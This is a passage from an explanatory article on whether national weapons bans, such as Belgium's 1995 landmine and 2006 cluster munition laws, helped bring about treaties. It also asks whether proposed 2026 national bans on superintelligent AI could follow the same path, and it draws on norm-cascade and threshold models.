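# National weapons bans that came before treaties, and whether AI bans could follow the same path

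## National weapons bans, weapons treaties and the order in which they came

A national weapons ban is a domestic law that forbids making, holding, using or trading a particular weapon in one country. A weapons treaty places a similar prohibition on every state that joins it. The treaty usually comes first, because governments that join one need domestic laws and penalties to carry it out. A few countries have banned a weapon before a treaty did, and Belgium is the best-known of them. According to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation*, Belgium became the first country to outlaw anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near, in 1995. In 2006 it became the first to outlaw cluster munitions, which scatter many smaller explosives over a wide area. States signed a treaty against the mines in December 1997 and one against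 cluster munitions in December 2008, each almost three years after Belgium's ban. These short gaps suggest a connection between the bans and the treaties, though the timing alone is far from proof.

### How a weapons treaty comes about

The "date" of a treaty can mean several things. Negotiations normally start from a mandate, which is a decision by a group of states to work on a stated subject, often by a deadline. Diplomats fight over the wording of mandates because an instruction to "discuss" a weapon can end in a report, while an instruction to "negotiate a legally binding instrument" is supposed to end in a treaty. Delegations then bargain over definitions, exceptions and deadlines until they adopt a text, and the treaty opens for signature. A state that signs does not yet have to follow the treaty's rules, but international law obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose. It takes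 on the full obligations by ratifying, usually after its parliament has approved. The treaty enters into force once the number of states it specifies have ratified it.

Even a keen supporter of a treaty can take months to ratify it after signing. According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Belgium* page, Belgium signed the Mine Ban Treaty on the day it opened, 3 December 1997, but ratified it on 4 September 1998, and the treaty took effect for Belgium on 1 March 1999. The whole process was quick for cluster munitions. According to EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Cluster Munitions*, a chapter of an online course on arms control, Norway announced its initiative in November 2006, the final negotiating conference met in Dublin in May 2008, signing began that December, and the treaty entered into force on 1 August 2010. By contrast, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened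 for signature in 1996 but has still not entered into force, because some of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so.

The most useful date for comparing a treaty with national laws is the day it opened for signature, because its text is fixed by then. A national law passed later may encourage other states to ratify the treaty, but it cannot have helped to produce it.

### The CCW and its consensus rule

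Much of the debate over new weapons takes place in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 and which has 128 parties. The convention contains general principles, and the restrictions are in protocols on particular weapons. The parties can add new protocols, but they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

Another chapter of the course, EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Historical overview of international humanitarian law and weapons rules*, gives the history of this rule. Before and between the world wars, states mostly made the laws of war by majority decision. Some great powers refused to ratify the resulting rules, which still bound everyone else. Cold War arms control worked differently because an agreement on nuclear arsenals was of little use without the states that had them. In the 1970s, Sweden and other neutral and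 non-aligned states tried to ban particular conventional weapons in new protocols to the Geneva Conventions. The major powers blocked these bans, and separate talks then produced the CCW, which deals with the laws of war but makes decisions the way arms control talks did.

The CCW has produced some agreements despite requiring consensus. In 1995 the parties agreed a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, and in 1996 they tightened the existing rules on mines. They could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines altogether, so Canada launched negotiations outside the CCW, known as the Ottawa Process, which led to the 1997 treaty. Much the same thing happened with cluster munitions in November 2006, when the CCW failed to adopt a negotiating mandate and Norway's foreign minister announced a separate conference. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, records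 that 46 countries committed at that conference, in February 2007, to finishing a treaty by the end of 2008. Diplomats call these talks the Oslo Process. No single objector had a veto in either process, but objectors could stay out, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

The latest failure concerns autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Belgium and six other states proposed negotiating binding rules. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia would not accept the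 word "negotiate" in the final document. The conference settled on "elaborate" instead. A group of government experts now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

The parties set up that group at their fifth review conference in 2016 and extended its work in 2023, according to the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025). Because the parties must reach consensus on procedure as well as substance, a state can also cause delay long before anyone discusses a text. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for that year's meeting only if the others restricted the participation of observers, so the delegates met informally. Where any one country can block an agreement, the likely result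 is a low common denominator, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

### Five kinds of national act

The measures countries take against a weapon differ in who adopts them, whom they bind and how easily a later government can undo them, but news reports tend to call them all "bans".

An early ban is a binding domestic law passed before any treaty banning the same thing is open for signature. Belgium's landmine Act of 9 March 1995 is the standard example. An early ban need not be permanent or complete. The bill in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsontwerp betreffende anti-personenmijnen, valstrikmijnen en soortgelijke mechanismen* (1995) forbade the Belgian state to use or acquire the mines for five years, with the option of renewal. A second Act, of 24 June 1996, ordered the destruction of existing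 stocks within three years, according to Reyn's *Letter dated 17 October 1996 from the Permanent Representative of Belgium* (1996) to the United Nations.

A moratorium suspends the use, export or testing of a weapon, usually for a limited time or until some condition is met. Norway declared one on cluster munitions in 2006, pending further tests. Because moratoriums leave the final decision open, they are easier to agree to than bans but can also lapse quietly.

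In a renunciation, a government gives up a weapon by executive decision, without a statute. President Richard Nixon did this in November 1969, when he announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. Congress did not have to vote, and a later president could have reversed the policy in the same way. A renunciation can still include destroying the weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Europe/Central Asia* quotes Austria's foreign minister as saying that his country had destroyed its considerable stocks of anti-personnel mines by the summer of 1995. The Austrian statute took effect only in 1997, so a list of statutes alone would date Austria's disarmament about a year and a half too late.

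An implementing law carries out a treaty that states have already agreed. Belgium later amended its 1995 law to comply fully with the Mine Ban Treaty, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* profile of the country. The same statute can therefore be an early ban in its first version and an implementing law in a later one, though only the first version could have influenced the negotiations.

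In 2018 the Belgian parliament passed a resolution asking the government to keep autonomous weapons out of the Belgian armed forces and to work for an international prohibition. The resolution created no offence or penalty, and a minister can ignore it without breaking the law, though it may carry political weight.

### The dates

The table lists six national acts and any treaties that followed them. The gap is the time from the national act to the day or month the treaty opened for signature.

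| Weapon or activity | National act | Treaty opened for signature | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | US renunciation, November 1969 | April 1972 | 2 years 5 months |
| Nuclear tests | US moratorium, October 1992 | September 1996 | just under 4 years |
| Anti-personnel mines | Belgian early ban, 9 March 1995 | 3 December 1997 | 2 years 9 months |
| Cluster munitions | Belgian early ban, February 2006 | 3 December 2008 | 2 years 10 months |
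| Depleted uranium ammunition | Belgian early ban, 22 March 2007 | none | 19 years so far |
| Autonomous weapons | Belgian resolution, 2018 | none | 8 years so far |

Some of these dates vary between sources. Jurist's *Belgium first country to ban cluster bombs* (2006) reported in February 2006 that the lower house had passed the cluster munition bill, which the upper house had approved the previous July. The online course dates the ban to May 2006, probably because a Belgian bill becomes law only when the monarch signs it, some time after the last vote. Counting from May shortens the gap to about two and a half years. The depleted uranium date is also the date of a vote, which the Campaign Against Depleted Uranium describes as unanimous.

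The course dates the Biological Weapons Convention to 1971, while the Belgian Red Cross (Croix-Rouge de Belgique) dates it to 1972. Both dates have a basis, because the UN General Assembly endorsed the text in December 1971 and the signing began in April 1972. The American halt to nuclear testing is hard to categorize because Congress wrote it into law. It was still a moratorium, since the law initially stopped tests for nine months and President Bill Clinton then extended the pause.

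Most of these weapons were already under partial international rules when individual countries acted against them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of bacteriological weapons in war but not their possession. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space for the states that joined it, but not underground. The CCW restricted how armies could lay mines. In each of these cases, the national act came before the comprehensive prohibition but after the international community had accepted that the weapon was a problem.

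The six cases also cannot show how often a national act leads to a treaty, because a country moved first in all of them. They do allow a smaller comparison. Belgium's parliament passed three early bans in twelve years, each with much the same claim to be the first in the world. Treaties followed two of them but not the third, on depleted uranium, so the absence of a Belgian law cannot explain the difference.

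### The same question about AI

Two bills of September 2026 raised the question of whether a national ban on AI should come before a treaty. Both concern artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human abilities across most tasks or could overpower human authorities. The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented his bill in London on 8 September, and Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that its backers meant it as a first step towards international rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled theirs in Washington on 23 September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Each bill would ban superintelligence at home and commit the government to seek a ban everywhere else. The British draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* by the campaign group ControlAI, gives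 that duty to a government minister, and the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes a similar instruction in the American bill. The Belgian landmine bill of 1995, by contrast, had three articles, none of which told the government to seek a treaty. Neither AI bill has become law, and British bills of this type very rarely do, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, already oppose a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. Sobel conceded in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that his bill might not produce such an agreement "on its own".

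### Example or symbol

Before the first of these laws passed, Belgian legislators had already described it both as symbolic and as a way to influence other countries. *Wetsontwerp betreffende anti-personenmijnen, valstrikmijnen en soortgelijke mechanismen* (1995), written by Coveliers, records a lower house committee's debate on the landmine bill on 15 February 1995. Speaking for his party, Coveliers fully supported the bill and called its content "éminemment symbolique" (eminently symbolic). Another member, Beaufays, argued that going first would let Belgium urge other countries to follow, both at a meeting of the world's parliaments that March and at the review of the CCW later that year.

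Beaufays argues that early national laws help to cause treaties. A country that has already given up a weapon can ask others to do the same without hypocrisy, and its example shows that an army can manage without the weapon. The preamble to the Mine Ban Treaty offers some support for this view because it welcomes the measures that states had taken "unilaterally" in earlier years. But this welcome is a courtesy and does not show that those measures influenced other states.

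The rival view is that the laws were symbols of a change already under way. Belgium had stopped producing anti-personnel mines in 1990 and banned their transfer in 1993, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, so part of what the law prohibited had already ended by 1995. An international campaign against the mines had been running since 1992, and Beaufays himself credited non-governmental organisations with the most determined work against them. That campaign could have produced both the Belgian law and the treaty, with neither causing the other. But the law did restrict an army that still held mines, and the defence minister had wanted to keep the option of using them in an emergency.

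Both views fit the dates in the table equally well, but they differ on what would have happened if the Belgian parliament had voted the bill down. If early laws cause treaties, the Mine Ban Treaty would have come later, in a weaker form, or not at all. If early laws are symbols, governments would still have signed the same text in Ottawa in December 1997.

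## What it means for a national law to bring about a treaty

An early ban is a catalyst if, without it, the treaty would have come later, been weaker or not come at all. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A law could bring a treaty forward by a year without changing its text, or it could help negotiators resist an exception that some army wanted but have no effect on the date. Social scientists call such claims counterfactuals because they depend on what would have happened if events had gone differently, for example if the Belgian landmine bill had been defeated.

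Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that researchers who cannot run experiments have only two ways to test a causal claim. They can imagine the case without the supposed cause and work out what would have followed, or look for real cases that are similar but lack the cause. A single case is never enough by itself because it provides too few degrees of freedom, a measure of the information available for a test. Degrees of freedom equal the number of cases minus the number of explanatory variables minus one, so one treaty with one suspected cause has minus one.

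Some historians refuse to use imagined cases at all. Fearon's main safeguard is a condition that the philosopher Nelson Goodman called cotenability. The imagined change must be compatible with everything else that the argument holds fixed. Suppose the Belgian bill had failed because the campaign against mines had collapsed. That collapse would have hurt the treaty too, so we could learn nothing about the law's effect from this case. A better case is one in which the bill ran out of time at the end of a parliamentary session, while the campaign and the views of other governments stayed as they were. Fearon expects specific policy decisions to meet this condition more easily than large causes such as nationalism. A vote on a three-article bill is a very specific decision.

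### Why coming first is not enough

It is easy to show that a national landmine ban came before the Mine Ban Treaty was signed in December 1997. That is weak evidence that the ban helped bring about the treaty, since many unrelated events also came before it.

The main rival explanation is that a common cause, such as a campaign, produced both the law and the treaty. Rutherford (2000), in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*, credits non-governmental organisations with the mine ban treaty. In his account, they used casualty figures and victims' stories to make governments and the public see mines as a humanitarian problem, and then persuaded governments that mines were unlawful, when all states had still considered them lawful as late as 1994. According to *Anti-personnel landmines*, a chapter of the EU Non-Proliferation eLearning course, the end of the Cold War also helped, because it reduced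 immediate threats and left smaller states freer to differ from the great powers.

None of this rules out the law as a cause, because a campaign can work through a law. If NGOs needed the Belgian statute to convince the next government, the campaign and the statute both caused the treaty. Fearon points out that an event can help to explain an outcome even if something else made that event inevitable. Evidence of a strong campaign therefore counts against the law only if the campaign would have won the same treaty just as soon without the law.

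A symbolic law expresses a position but does not change how its own country or any other behaves. A weapons ban is probably symbolic if the country's army has never owned the weapon and no local company wants to make it. Many laws disarm their own country but do not influence any other, so they are neither symbols nor catalysts.

Fearon also warns against treating every event that an outcome depended on as a cause of it. His example comes from Pascal, who remarked that history would have gone differently if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, since Mark Antony might not have fallen in love with her. Even if the First World War depended on the shape of her nose, few people would call it a cause of the war. An early ban could matter in the same accidental way, for instance if an official who lost the argument over it at home moved to Geneva and happened to break a deadlock there. The law would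 then meet the definition of a catalyst, but it would not be a useful precedent, because other parliaments would have no reason to expect their own laws to have the same effect.

### How a law could act abroad

A national law can bring about a treaty in at least six ways. It can show that a ban is feasible, because other defence ministries can see an army manage without the weapon. It can also supply definitions and exceptions for other parliaments or treaty negotiators to copy. Sometimes it may only need to persuade one government, which then does the diplomatic work. Garcia (2012) argues in *Banning Evil* that Belgium's cluster munition law helped persuade Norway in this way.

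Campaigners in other countries can cite the law when their own ministers call a ban unrealistic. Within an alliance, one member's ban raises awkward questions about joint operations, shared bases and moving stockpiles. The other members may then find it harder to defend the weapon as a common need. A ban on making, trading or financing a weapon can also cut off money or supply if the country has firms or banks that matter to the trade.

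| Route | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shows that a ban is feasible | Another defence ministry cites the first country's experience and drops its objection | That ministry had already decided it could do without the weapon |
| Supplies a text | Later laws or treaty drafts repeat distinctive wording, and the drafters say where they found it | The wording comes from an older treaty, or one campaign group wrote both texts |
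| Persuades the next government | Cabinet papers or ministers' accounts show an undecided government changing its mind after the law | The government had already promised to act, for instance in an election programme |
| Gives campaigners an example | Campaigners cite the law abroad and officials there have to respond | New supporters arrive no faster after the law than before it |
| Breaks unity in an alliance | Allies protest, and some later change their policy or their joint plans | The law exempts allied forces, or the allies carry on as before |
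| Cuts off money or supply | A producer closes a line, a bank sells its holdings or deliveries fall | The country had no producers, or production moves elsewhere |

Garcia reports that NATO allies resented Belgium's cluster munition ban and that arms manufacturers strongly resisted it. Both groups evidently expected the law to harm their interests, but a government can resent an ally's law for years without changing its own policy. Belgium's landmine law seems weak on two of the routes, because its three articles gave other drafters little to copy and Belgium had already stopped producing the mines.

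The feasibility route depends on why states give up weapons. Realist scholars, who explain world politics by power and security, tend to hold that states ban only weapons with little military use. If they are right, other armies already knew they could manage without mines and learned nothing from Belgium's example. Petrova (2018) rejects this view in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*. She argues that NGOs took the question away from military commanders and arms control diplomats and contested the military case in public, using principles already in the laws of war.

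### The life cycle of a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives an influential account of how a rule spreads from a few countries to most of them. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and divides a norm's life into emergence, cascade and internalisation. During emergence, committed people called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments one by one. The cascade begins once enough governments have adopted the norm. They press the rest to adopt it too, and the rest do so because they want to look legitimate, fit in and be well thought of. Once a norm is fully internalised, hardly anyone debates it.

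The tipping point is when a norm's emergence turns into a cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that it rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm. Votes for women are one of their main examples. By 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls meeting of 1848, twenty states had women's suffrage, about a third of the total. About 48 more countries adopted it in the next twenty years, including some where no domestic movement was demanding it. Great powers do not always have to lead. New Zealand, Australia and Finland went first, and the United States and the United Kingdom followed ten to twenty years later.

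An early ban belongs to the emergence stage, when domestic politics has most influence on whether a country adopts a norm. Many norms also fail at this stage. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that scholars have no theory of why tipping happens and cannot predict when it will.

They add that some states matter more than others. A state is critical if the norm would fail in its purpose without that state's support. By this standard, a country that neither made nor used landmines could not have been critical. Britain and France, which produced them, may have helped to start the cascade when they backed the treaty in mid-1997. Belgium is an intermediate case because it was a former producer that still held mines when it banned them. Some states may not change their position even after a large cascade. *Do Wishes Matter?* (Varda and Popadić, 2025) examines this limit in the landmine case.

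### Thresholds

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) presents a model that could explain tipping. It covers riots, strikes and other situations in which people's choices depend on how many others have already acted. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person joins in. If *r*(*t*) is the number who have acted by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the number whose thresholds are *x* or lower, then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)). The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*.

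Ten hypothetical states, A to J, are considering a ban on the same weapon. State A needs no earlier adopters, B needs one, C needs two, and so on up to J, which needs nine. A passes its ban, which is enough for B to follow. Those two bans are enough for C, and eventually all ten states have a ban. If B needed two earlier adopters instead of one and nothing else changed, A would still pass its ban, but no other state would follow.

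State A passes the same law for the same reasons in both worlds. In the original world, the law is a catalyst because no other state would have acted without it. In the altered world, it has no effect abroad, and if A never had the weapon, it is purely symbolic. The two worlds differ only in B, so a historian who studied only A's parliament would not find the difference.

A common cause could also produce the ten laws in the same order, and even on the same dates, as in the original chain. This could happen if a campaign had persuaded all ten governments separately, so that every threshold was zero, but some parliaments worked faster than others.

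| Invented world | Thresholds of A to J | Bans if A legislates | Bans if A's bill fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0, 1, 2, 3 ... 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Chain with a gap | 0, 2, 2, 3 ... 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Common cause | 0 for every state | 10 | 9 |

One country's ban may lead a second country to support a treaty, or a common cause may lead to both the ban and the second country's support. These cases differ only in what the second country would have done without the first country's ban, which nobody can observe. Evidence about the particular ways the ban could have influenced the second country can be used instead, because it can show whether that country was waiting for the ban or for something else.

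Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99. All 100 riot, but if one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, only one person breaks a window and the rest look on. He concludes that it is hazardous to infer what individuals wanted from what the group did. Chance also matters a great deal. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city with the same even spread of thresholds, about half will produce one rioter or none.

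Personal ties can also change the result. Granovetter describes a person who will join a riot once half the crowd has. If 48 out of 100 people are rioting, this person doesn't join. But if 20 of the 100 are friends, 15 of them rioting, and the person counts each friend twice, the total becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and the person joins. A government may likewise give more weight to a close ally's ban than to bans in several distant countries.

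States differ from the crowds in Granovetter's model in at least two ways. The model takes thresholds as given, whereas campaigners and diplomats put much of their effort into lowering them. Governments can also negotiate a treaty that binds each of them only if enough others join, which removes the risk of going second. In the chain with a gap, B and C could agree to act together, and the remaining states would then follow.

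### Small states that want to lead

*Small States and New Norms of Warfare* (Petrova, 2007) finds that Belgium and Norway both led in the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, but in different ways. At home, action came from committed individuals, partnerships between policymakers and NGOs, and media interest. What each country then did abroad depended partly on its national identity and diplomatic traditions. A country can therefore pass a pioneering law without being the one that turns it into a treaty.

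In *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, Petrova (2019) examines the states that came next. She argues that the cascades of support for the landmine and cluster munition bans started earlier than existing theory predicts, and that governments joined early because they wanted to be leaders. NGOs encouraged them with praise, whereas the usual account is that NGOs shame states that lag behind. In the appendix, she counts the states that supported each ban. For landmines, the number rose from 4 in August 1994 to 11 in January 1995, 12 in March, when the Belgian law passed, and 21 in October. When Canada revealed its plan for separate talks in April 1996, 29 states, or 15 per cent of all states, supported an immediate ban. About 30 states supported a cluster munition treaty when Norway announced its own initiative.

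Finnemore and Sikkink, by contrast, place the landmine tipping point at about 60 states in May 1997, when the Ottawa Process was well under way. Petrova's earlier date makes each early supporter, including Belgium, more important. But she counts states that made government statements or adopted policies as well as those that passed laws, and her count had reached 11 two months before Belgium's law.

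Petrova's *Status-Seeking and Non-Hegemonic Normative Development* extends the argument to African and Latin American states, which scholars usually portray as slow to adopt new norms. She describes them as champions of both treaties, attracted by the chance to show independence and raise their standing. On this view, opposition from great powers helped the treaties succeed, because a small state could show leadership by supporting something the United States resisted. NGOs deliberately encouraged governments to compete for that role.

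If Petrova is right, an early ban may work partly by giving one country a distinction that others then want. That motive is also a reason for doubt, because a government can gain prestige from a law that requires it to give up nothing, and if many governments were competing to lead, another would probably have done so if Belgium had not.

### The early laws that nobody remembers

The best-known early bans are well known largely because treaties followed them. Belgium's ban on depleted uranium ammunition is easy to overlook because no treaty followed it. Anyone who starts from the treaties and searches backwards will find the successful early laws and miss the others. This selection bias makes early laws look more powerful than they are.

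The remedy is to compare two rates. Sekhon, a political scientist who writes on research methods, argues that case studies need conditional probabilities, meaning how often an outcome occurs when the supposed cause is present and how often when it is absent. In an invented example, parliaments passed early bans on 10 weapons and treaties followed for 4 of them, while another 30 weapons had no early ban and 3 of those got treaties. The rates are 40 per cent and 10 per cent, which would be some evidence that early bans help. Someone who studied only the seven treaties would find that early bans preceded four of them, but could not calculate either rate.

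The depleted uranium ban, which no treaty followed, disproves only the claim that an early law is always enough to produce a treaty. Early laws could still make treaties more likely. Sekhon draws the same distinction in discussing Theda Skocpol's theory that foreign threats contribute to social revolutions. He accepts Barbara Geddes's criticism if the theory means that threats always produce revolutions, but finds that her own data support the theory if it means that threats make revolutions more likely.

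Even if treaties followed much more often for weapons with an early national ban than for those without one, the ban and the treaty could have a common cause, because parliaments may choose to ban weapons that are already unpopular. The figures would also be hard to collect. Most weapons never attract a campaign, and a researcher who counted all of them as cases without an early ban could get almost any result.

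### Laws that matter only at home

A parliament may have good reasons to ban a weapon even if no other country follows. Whatever its effect on the treaty, the Belgian landmine law took away an option that the defence minister had wanted to keep. A statute also outlasts the government that passes it, so a later minister who wanted the weapon back would have to ask parliament publicly to repeal the ban. A country gives up little by banning a weapon nobody wants, but the ban matters most in a crisis, so a law that looks symbolic when it passes may later restrain an army. Citizens can also reasonably want their country to refuse a weapon they think is wrong, even if refusing it saves no one elsewhere.

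The strength of this reply depends on what the country gives up. A country that bans a weapon it does not need loses almost nothing if other countries ignore its example. If it gives up something that its rivals value and will keep, the domestic benefits may not justify the ban, and the case for going first then depends on whether other countries are likely to follow.

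## Belgium's 1995 landmine law and the Mine Ban Treaty

On 10 March 1994 the Belgian senators Roger Lallemand and Martine Dardenne, with seven colleagues from across the parties, introduced a bill to stop Belgium making, importing or exporting anti-personnel mines. Lallemand and Dardenne (1994), in *Proposition de loi relative aux mines anti-personnel et pièges*, feared that the existing CCW rules on mines would be hard to apply because nobody could supervise or compel the countries concerned. They hoped a Belgian ban would inspire other states at the 1995 meeting to revise those rules.

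Outside parliament, groups such as the Belgian section of Handicap International, a charity that supports people disabled by war, lobbied for the ban. In *Unacceptable Harm*, a history published by the UN's disarmament research institute, Borrie (2009) credits the law to this lobbying and to skilful manoeuvring by Lallemand and Dardenne. He writes that the military was "dead set against" a ban at first, gradually gave ground under pressure, and never tried to organise a lobby of its own.

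The defence minister did resist in the Senate, proposing an amendment to keep mines available in an emergency. Coveliers records that the minister's representative gave a House committee three reasons for the minister's doubts: mines protected soldiers, Belgium owed solidarity to its NATO allies, and a Belgian law would do nothing for Cambodia. On solidarity, the representative cited President Clinton, who in September 1994 had proposed abolishing mines in the long run and using self-destructing ones in the meantime. He added that the Belgian army marked its minefields so that it could recover the mines afterwards.

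The committee approved the bill unanimously on 15 February 1995. Several members wanted a permanent ban rather than a five-year one, but they accepted the limit because they were in a hurry. The CCW review was due in September, and one of them, Saussus, asked whether Belgium had completed its own ratification of the convention, because otherwise it would attend the review as an observer without a vote. The government had deposited the ratification papers eight days earlier. Borrie dates the law's passage to 2 March, and the Act is dated 9 March, about ten weeks before the general election of 21 May.

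### What the law banned

The bill on which Coveliers reported amended a 1933 Act on the manufacture, sale and carrying of weapons. It added anti-personnel mines, booby traps and similar devices to the Act's list of prohibited weapons, which already included daggers, swordsticks and folding guns. Nobody could make, repair, sell, import or transport a weapon on the list. The Act allowed an exception for prohibited weapons, but the bill removed it for mines. This part of the ban had no time limit.

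The 1933 Act did not apply to arms that the state ordered for itself, so a separate article dealt with the army. It forbade the state to use, acquire or supply mines for five years, except to train people who clear them. The cabinet could renew this ban for five years at a time, any number of times, without asking parliament. If the cabinet did not renew it, the ban would lapse in 2000. The article did not mention the mines that the army already held.

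Borrie says the law was not a total ban because it did not prohibit stockpiling and would run for only five years unless extended. The text supports him with regard to the state. For everyone else, the ban was permanent and also covered storage, according to the MP Van der Maelen, whose account appears in Cuyt (1996), *Wetsvoorstel tot wijziging van de wet van 3 januari 1933*.

The law's sponsors had assumed that the army would scrap nearly all of its roughly 350,000 mines, but the defence ministry decided to keep 120,000, officially to train deminers. Members challenged the minister in October 1995, and Van der Maelen's party realised that the army had broken no law, because the law did not ban stockpiling. He introduced a second bill. The text that the Belgian Chamber of Representatives (1996) sent on in May also banned stockpiling, and it became the Act of June 1996 on destroying the army's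 stocks. The ban kept its five-year limit until parliament passed the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsontwerp betreffende het definitieve verbod op antipersoonsmijnen* (2000), a bill to make it permanent. By then the Mine Ban Treaty had bound Belgium for a year.

The committee left two other points unresolved. Senators had told the defence minister that he did not need an emergency exception, because in a case of *force majeure* the army could use even prohibited weapons. His representative welcomed this as a guarantee for the troops. Coveliers objected that a weapon banned in ordinary war because of the suffering it causes could not become acceptable in an emergency. He also pointed out that the penalties in the 1933 Act now applied, so a minister who broke the ban could in theory face prosecution. The justice minister promised a note on the subject, but it was not ready when the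 committee finished.

### What it cost Belgium

Belgium had once been a major exporter of mines. The company Poudres Réunies de Belgique made six types of anti-personnel mine, and Belgian mines have turned up in at least eight countries, including Angola and Iraq, according to Landmine Monitor's *Belgium Mine Ban Policy*. The company stopped production in 1990 and went bankrupt in 1993. The bill therefore did not threaten any Belgian mine factory, which helps explain why nobody from industry fought it.

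The law's effect on exports is harder to judge. Landmine Monitor dates Belgium's ban on transfers to 1993, but the MP Beaufays told the House committee that mines were still in the second category of the export rules. The new law would automatically move them into the first category, which contained weapons that nobody could import, export or carry through the country. The law probably turned a policy of refusing exports into a legal prohibition, and it extended that prohibition to parts and manufacturing technology.

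The army was giving up a weapon it had last used in Korea in 1951, as another MP, Verhoeven, pointed out. The minister told Cuyt's committee in March 1996 that the government had decided, independently of the law, to scrap two-thirds of the stock because of new NATO standards. The contract covered 213,000 Belgian mines. Only the destruction of the remaining mines depended on the Act of June 1996. Landmine Monitor reports that about 433,441 mines had been destroyed by September 1997, some 93,000 more than the ministry had told parliament it possessed.

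The 1995 law restrained the army abroad. According to the minister, the government invoked it during UN and NATO operations to oppose rules of engagement that would have allowed Belgian troops to lay mines. This is good evidence that the law was not purely symbolic. Its effect on soldiers in the field also worried some members. Mairesse, who had praised the law, asked how Belgium would now protect those soldiers and what the alternative would cost.

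### Moratoriums and bans elsewhere

In October 1992, more than two years before Belgium passed its law, the US Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Patrick Leahy that stopped American exports of anti-personnel mines for one year. Congress later extended the halt. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in the same month, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The American government then proposed a moratorium at the UN, and in December 1993 the General Assembly called on states to stop exporting anti-personnel mines that posed grave dangers to civilians. Belgium's 1993 transfer ban was one of several national moratoriums that exporters announced in this period.

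The Belgian law went further than a moratorium on exports because it barred a NATO army from using mines. An export moratorium still allows an army to lay the mines it has, and a government can support one to protect civilians abroad or simply because its firms no longer sell many mines.

Soon after the Belgian vote, EU governments agreed on a common but partial export moratorium in May 1995, and the European Parliament called for a complete ban in June. The timing is weak evidence that the governments were following Belgium, because their moratorium dealt with exports, which the UN resolution had already covered, and they still disagreed about whether their armies should give up mines.

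Austria, which later passed a full statutory ban, is more likely to have followed Belgium's example. But it destroyed its stocks within months of the Belgian vote, so it had probably decided to give up mines before Belgium passed its law. Germany renounced the mines by executive decision in April 1996. By then the international talks had run into trouble, and the German government had reasons to act that were unrelated to Belgium.

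### From Vienna to Ottawa

The CCW review that the Belgian senators had been waiting for opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995 and ended in October without agreement on mines. Delegates met again in Geneva and in May 1996 accepted tighter rules, which banned mines that detectors could not find but still let armies use others. Belgium, which had already passed its own ban, did not get the result it wanted.

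Belgian politicians were already debating what their example had achieved. The minister told Cuyt's committee in March 1996 that no country had previously taken a unilateral step of this size, but that a large majority of states had not followed. Mairesse warned that Belgium risked becoming an "éternel pionnier" (eternal pioneer) if the rest of the world did not move, and wanted to see how other countries responded before passing the second bill. Eeman thought it naive to give up a weapon that others would probably use without hesitation, and announced that his group would abstain. Van der Maelen was more hopeful, saying that the world was fairly close to agreeing on a total ban. He cited the American ambassador to the UN, who had called for one after visiting Angola.

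Canada got around the deadlock. On 22 April 1996, the opening day of the last Geneva session, it told other delegations that it would hold a separate meeting on what to do next. Fifty states, not counting observers, took part in the meeting in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October. At the end, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty, which they had yet to negotiate. The invitation surprised many diplomats there, including some from friendly governments. It gave the talks a deadline and freed them from the CCW's consensus rule.

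Austria drafted the treaty text. Belgium was one of a small core group of governments that steered the process. It hosted a conference in Brussels from 24 to 27 June 1997, where 97 states endorsed a declaration in favour of concluding a ban by the end of the year. The final negotiations took place in Oslo that September. The table continues Petrova's count of supporters up to the signing. The first five figures are the numbers of governments that had declared support for a ban, and the others are the numbers of states that took part in the Ottawa meeting, endorsed the Brussels Declaration or signed the treaty.

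| Month | States | Event |
|---|---|---|
| August 1994 | 4 | Belgian bill before the Senate |
| March 1995 | 12 | Belgian law |
| October 1995 | 21 | Vienna talks end without agreement on mines |
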